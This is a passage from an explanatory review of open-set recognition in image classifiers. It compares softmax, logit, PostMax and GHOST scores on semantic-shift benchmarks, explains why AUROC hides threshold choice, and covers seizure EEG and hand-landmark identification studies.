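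Logits help only if unknown inputs have lower logits than known ones, and Vaze and colleagues explain why they often do. Apart from the bias, a logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Once the network classifies an example correctly, a longer feature vector lowers the loss further. If the example is hard, a long vector also raises the logits of wrong classes, so training keeps the vector short. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, known and unknown images began with feature vectors of similar length, but those of the known classes grew much more during training. The length alone was a good novelty score, which fits the familiarity hypothesis.

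The largest logit's advantage over softmax depends on how the network was trained. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained a network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared how well each score detected images from six other datasets. The largest logit had an average AUROC of 0.944, against 0.934 for softmax. When they trained the network with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, softmax did better, with 0.878 against 0.866 for the logit.

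### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

The standard benchmarks choose their unknown classes mostly at random. A network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks may have to reject bees and porcupines, which it could do using differences in colour and texture. Vaze and colleagues built a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which sorts unknown classes by how similar they are in meaning to the known ones.

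For ImageNet, they measured each unknown class's resemblance to the known classes by counting the steps to each of the 1,000 known classes in the WordNet hierarchy and adding them up. They used these totals to choose 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard unknown classes. For birds, cars and aircraft, they used labelled attributes, such as the shape of a bird's bill. The table gives results for the largest logit.

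| Known classes | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC, easy unknowns | AUROC, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 98 car models | 97.1% | 0.940 | 0.822 |
| 50 aircraft models | 91.7% | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 |

ARPL did a little better on cars and ImageNet and worse on birds and aircraft, so again the specialised method had no clear advantage. How closely the unknown classes resembled the known ones mattered much more than how many there were. On ImageNet, moving from easy to hard unknowns lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, whereas going from 1,000 randomly chosen unknown classes to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6. Openness depends only on the number of classes, so using it to predict difficulty would have given the opposite result.

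The table also shows that accuracy on known classes is a poor predictor of rejection performance across datasets. The car classifier made about a third as many errors on known classes as the aircraft classifier, but it was no better at rejecting hard unknowns.

Larger networks are another exception. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) tested the softmax score on the same easy and hard ImageNet classes with two very large networks, MAE-H and ConvNeXtV2-H, which are far newer than the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues used.

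| Network | Softmax, easy / hard | Largest logit, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.75 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| MAE-H | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.71 |

The comparison spans two studies, so small differences mean little. Still, softmax showed no visible gain in AUROC despite years of progress in classification, and the logit, which had beaten softmax on small benchmarks, fell behind it. Among the training methods Wang and colleagues compared, higher closed-set accuracy was associated with better detection on small datasets but worse detection on large ones. They compared few methods, so this is weaker evidence than the correlation across many architectures. They also found that training on sampled unknowns was the best approach on small benchmarks, but on large ones it often did worse than ordinary training.

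In other comparisons, results also depended on the kind of unknown. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested methods on misclassified known images, unknown classes that share a broad category with a known one, and entirely different images such as house numbers. Combining several networks worked best overall, but every method succeeded only on a specific type of input. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, compared more methods on the three ImageNet protocols with known unknowns. Most still did poorly on unknown unknowns, especially those resembling the known classes.

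### What the AUROC leaves out

None of the AUROC figures above depend on a particular choice of threshold. AUROC averages the share of known inputs accepted over every possible rate of false acceptance, including rates that no user would tolerate. A deployed system has one threshold, which somebody has to choose before the unknown inputs arrive.

Suppose known inputs have scores spread evenly from 5 to 10, and an engineer tests the system on unknown inputs with scores spread evenly from 0 to 5. A threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. Later, the system receives unknown inputs with scores spread evenly from 3 to 7. The AUROC is still a respectable 0.90, but the system now accepts half of the unknown inputs. A threshold of 7 would reject them all, but it would also reject 40 per cent of the known inputs, and the engineer had no reason to choose it based on the original test.

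Real scores show the same problem. For *Open Horizons*, a 2025 class project at the University of Arizona, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP features, with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown. The Mahalanobis distance and the energy score had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.877 and 0.875. But at thresholds that rejected 95 per cent of the unknown images, the energy score kept 62 per cent of the known images and the Mahalanobis distance only 48 per cent. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers set the thresholds using the unknown test images.

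*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024) proposes a measure that includes the choice of threshold. For a threshold θ, open-set accuracy is

OSA(θ) = α · CCR(θ) + (1 − α) · URR(θ)

CCR is the correct classification rate, URR is the share of unknown inputs rejected, and α is the weight on known inputs. If α is the share of known inputs in the test, OSA is the share of all answers that are right. The wildlife camera with 300 known animals and 100 lynxes had a CCR of 0.85 and a URR of 0.60. Its OSA is therefore 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 0.79, which is 315 right answers out of 400.

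To measure operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), an engineer finds the threshold with the highest open-set accuracy (OSA) on a validation set of known images and surrogate unknown ones, then applies it unchanged to a test set with different unknowns. The OSA on that test set is the OOSA. This method needs the surrogate unknowns to choose the threshold, but not to train the network.

### PostMax

The same paper introduces PostMax, which divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. On networks trained on ImageNet, the paper finds that unknown images usually have longer vectors than known ones. This differs from the explanation of why logits work, in which a short vector was a sign of an unknown input.

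In one illustration, a large network assigned images from several collections to the same class. Twenty real examples of that class had an average vector length of 3.48, while the averages for wrongly assigned unknown images ranged from 5.26 to 5.92. The unknown images activated many features that were inactive for the real examples, which added up to a high logit. Dividing the logit by this length gave an average of 2.64 for the real examples and 1.49 to 1.84 for the unknown images. The raw logits must have been nearly useless for separating the two groups, since multiplying the two averages gives roughly 9 for the real examples and 8 to 10 for the unknown images.

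PostMax then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve from extreme value theory, to the divided logits of correctly classified training images, and uses it to turn each new value into a probability. The probability rises with the value, so this step does not change which of two inputs looks more familiar. Any gain in AUROC must therefore come from the division.

The next table compares PostMax with softmax on Hiera-H, a large network trained on ImageNet. The surrogate unknowns came from the hard ImageNet classes in the first five rows and from the easy ones in the last row.

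| Unknown images in the test | AUROC, PostMax | AUROC, softmax | OOSA, PostMax | OOSA, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| NINCO | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.864 | 0.814 |
| Textures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.764 | 0.756 |
| Easy ImageNet classes | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.818 | 0.740 |
| Hard ImageNet classes | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.634 | 0.673 |

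PostMax has the highest AUROC in every row, by at least 4 points. With a threshold fixed in advance, its lead shrinks to a tenth of a point on NINCO, a collection checked to contain no ImageNet objects, and plain softmax does better on the hard ImageNet classes. The threshold that suited easy unknowns did not suit hard ones, and the mismatch lowered PostMax's results more. The paper describes those hard classes as a fine-grained categorisation problem more than a typical open-set one.

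OOSA also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of known and unknown inputs. The surrogate sets were about as large as the sets of known validation images, but about five sixths of the test images in the last two rows were unknown. If every image counts equally, as in most of the paper's experiments, a system that rejected everything would score about 0.83 on both rows, more than either method. The measure is informative only if the engineer can estimate the share of unknown inputs, which the paper assumes is usually possible.

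### GHOST

GHOST, from several of the same researchers, replaces the length of the feature vector with its distance from what is normal for the predicted class. For each class and each feature, the program computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the correctly classified training images. For a new image with features φ, it takes the predicted class, adds up the deviations and divides the logit z by the sum:

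s = Σ_d |φ_d − μ_d| / σ_d,  score = z / s

Suppose deer have two features with means of 4 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A deer with features 5 and 1.5 is one standard deviation from each mean, so s = 2, and a logit of 8 gives a score of 8/2 = 4. A lynx with features 4 and 3 has s = 0 + 4 = 4, so a logit of 9 gives a score of only 9/4 = 2.25. The lynx would have scored higher than the deer on the raw logit, and also under PostMax, which divides by the length of the feature vector, because the lynx's vector is slightly shorter.

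Rabinowitz and colleagues compared the scores on MAE-H, with ImageNet classes as the known classes. They measured the AUROC and the share of unknown images accepted at a threshold that keeps 95 per cent of the closed-set accuracy. An engineer could set that threshold from known images alone, although they set it using the test images.

| Unknown images | AUROC: GHOST / softmax / logit | Unknowns accepted: GHOST / softmax / logit |
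|---|---|---|
| Easy ImageNet classes | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 48% / 53% / 54% |
| Hard ImageNet classes | 0.81 / 0.75 / 0.71 | 53% / 64% / 64% |
| NINCO | 0.91 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 35% / 51% / 51% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.95 / 0.87 / 0.82 | 17% / 39% / 39% |

GHOST is ahead on both measures, but it still accepts about half of the unknown ImageNet images. Softmax beats the logit by 4 or 5 points of AUROC, but the two perform almost equally at this threshold.

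GHOST's accuracy also varies less across the known classes. A single threshold can reject most images of a difficult class while accepting nearly all images of an easy one. To measure this variation, Rabinowitz and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the classes' correct classification rates by their mean. With NINCO as the unknowns and a threshold that accepted 10 per cent of them, the ratio was 0.21 for GHOST and 0.45 for softmax.

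GHOST does not always outperform softmax. On photographs of places, its AUROC was higher with one network (0.830 against 0.823) but lower with the other (0.827 against 0.832). It also did poorly on DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network in which more of the features departed from the bell curve that the method relies on.

Neither PostMax nor GHOST bounds the accepted region in general. Apart from the bias, PostMax's score depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so a vector ten times as long gets the same score. GHOST's score can fall as the vector moves farther out in a given direction, but not necessarily to zero, because the logit and the sum of deviations both grow in proportion to the distance and their ratio approaches a constant. If the threshold is below that constant, the accepted region has no limit in that direction. The good results of both methods suggest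 that unbounded regions cause few of the errors in these tests.

### Pretrained features, seizures and hands

Large pretrained networks don't always provide suitable features. In the Arizona project, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.65 on frozen ResNet-50 features, 0.71 on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.87 on CLIP. Energy thresholds that rejected 95 per cent of the unknown images kept 15 per cent of the known images with either ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-Tiny. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on CIFAR-10, also with six known and four unknown classes, and reached an AUROC of 0.936 using the largest logit as the score. The choice of classes differed, but training on the known classes seems to have mattered more than the size of the network.

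Results can be much worse on data other than photographs. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) tested seven scores on recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures. They adapted a pretrained network to three common seizure types at a time, leaving out a fourth. The unknown inputs were that fourth type and four rare types that the network never trained on.

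For the rare types, the average AUROC ranged from 0.55 for softmax to 0.66 for the Mahalanobis distance. Energy had 0.64, the largest logit 0.63 and GHOST 0.59. Boult is one of GHOST's developers, so the test had no obvious bias against it. The differences among the best scores were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For the common type left out of training, every score was between 0.54 and 0.58, close to chance. The protocol sets the threshold to reject 5 per cent of the known recordings from a separate group of patients, but the published results use thresholds chosen from the unknown recordings. When the threshold accepted 10 per cent of the recordings of rare types, the best score named only 26 per cent of the known recordings correctly.

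The classifiers had low accuracies, between 55 and 74 per cent, which is consistent with the link between accuracy and rejection. Among them, however, the most accurate was the worst at detecting its left-out seizure type, and the least accurate was the best. This doesn't clearly contradict the link, because each classifier was tested on a different unknown type. The patients with rare seizures were also new to the network, so some of its apparent skill at detecting new seizure types may come from detecting new people.

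Recognising people is an open-set problem. In *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues (2026) identified 21 people from the positions of their finger joints in static poses, treating each person in turn as the unknown. To set the threshold without the unknown person's data, they withheld one of the enrolled people, chose the threshold at which false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, and applied it unchanged in the test.

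A tree ensemble with an ordinary confidence threshold rejected 85 per cent of the unknown person's samples and 8 per cent of the known people's. A neural network with OpenMax rejected 73 per cent of the unknown person's samples and 25 per cent of the known people's. The tree ensemble's threshold had balanced false acceptances and false rejections for the withheld person, but for the real unknown person the rates were 15 per cent and 8 per cent.

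The tree ensemble was also the most accurate on the enrolled people, at 99.5 per cent against 95.1 per cent for the network with OpenMax. This agrees with the argument for good closed-set classifiers, although Moharrer and colleagues cite other biometrics researchers, Su and colleagues, who hold that strong closed-set models need not reject strangers well because they are not trained to do so. The size of the gap is uncertain because the protocol trains on the enrolled people and then evaluates on the complete dataset, so the known test samples appear to be the training samples. Tree ensembles can fit their training data almost perfectly, which would raise their confidence on those samples and make the unknown person easier to distinguish.
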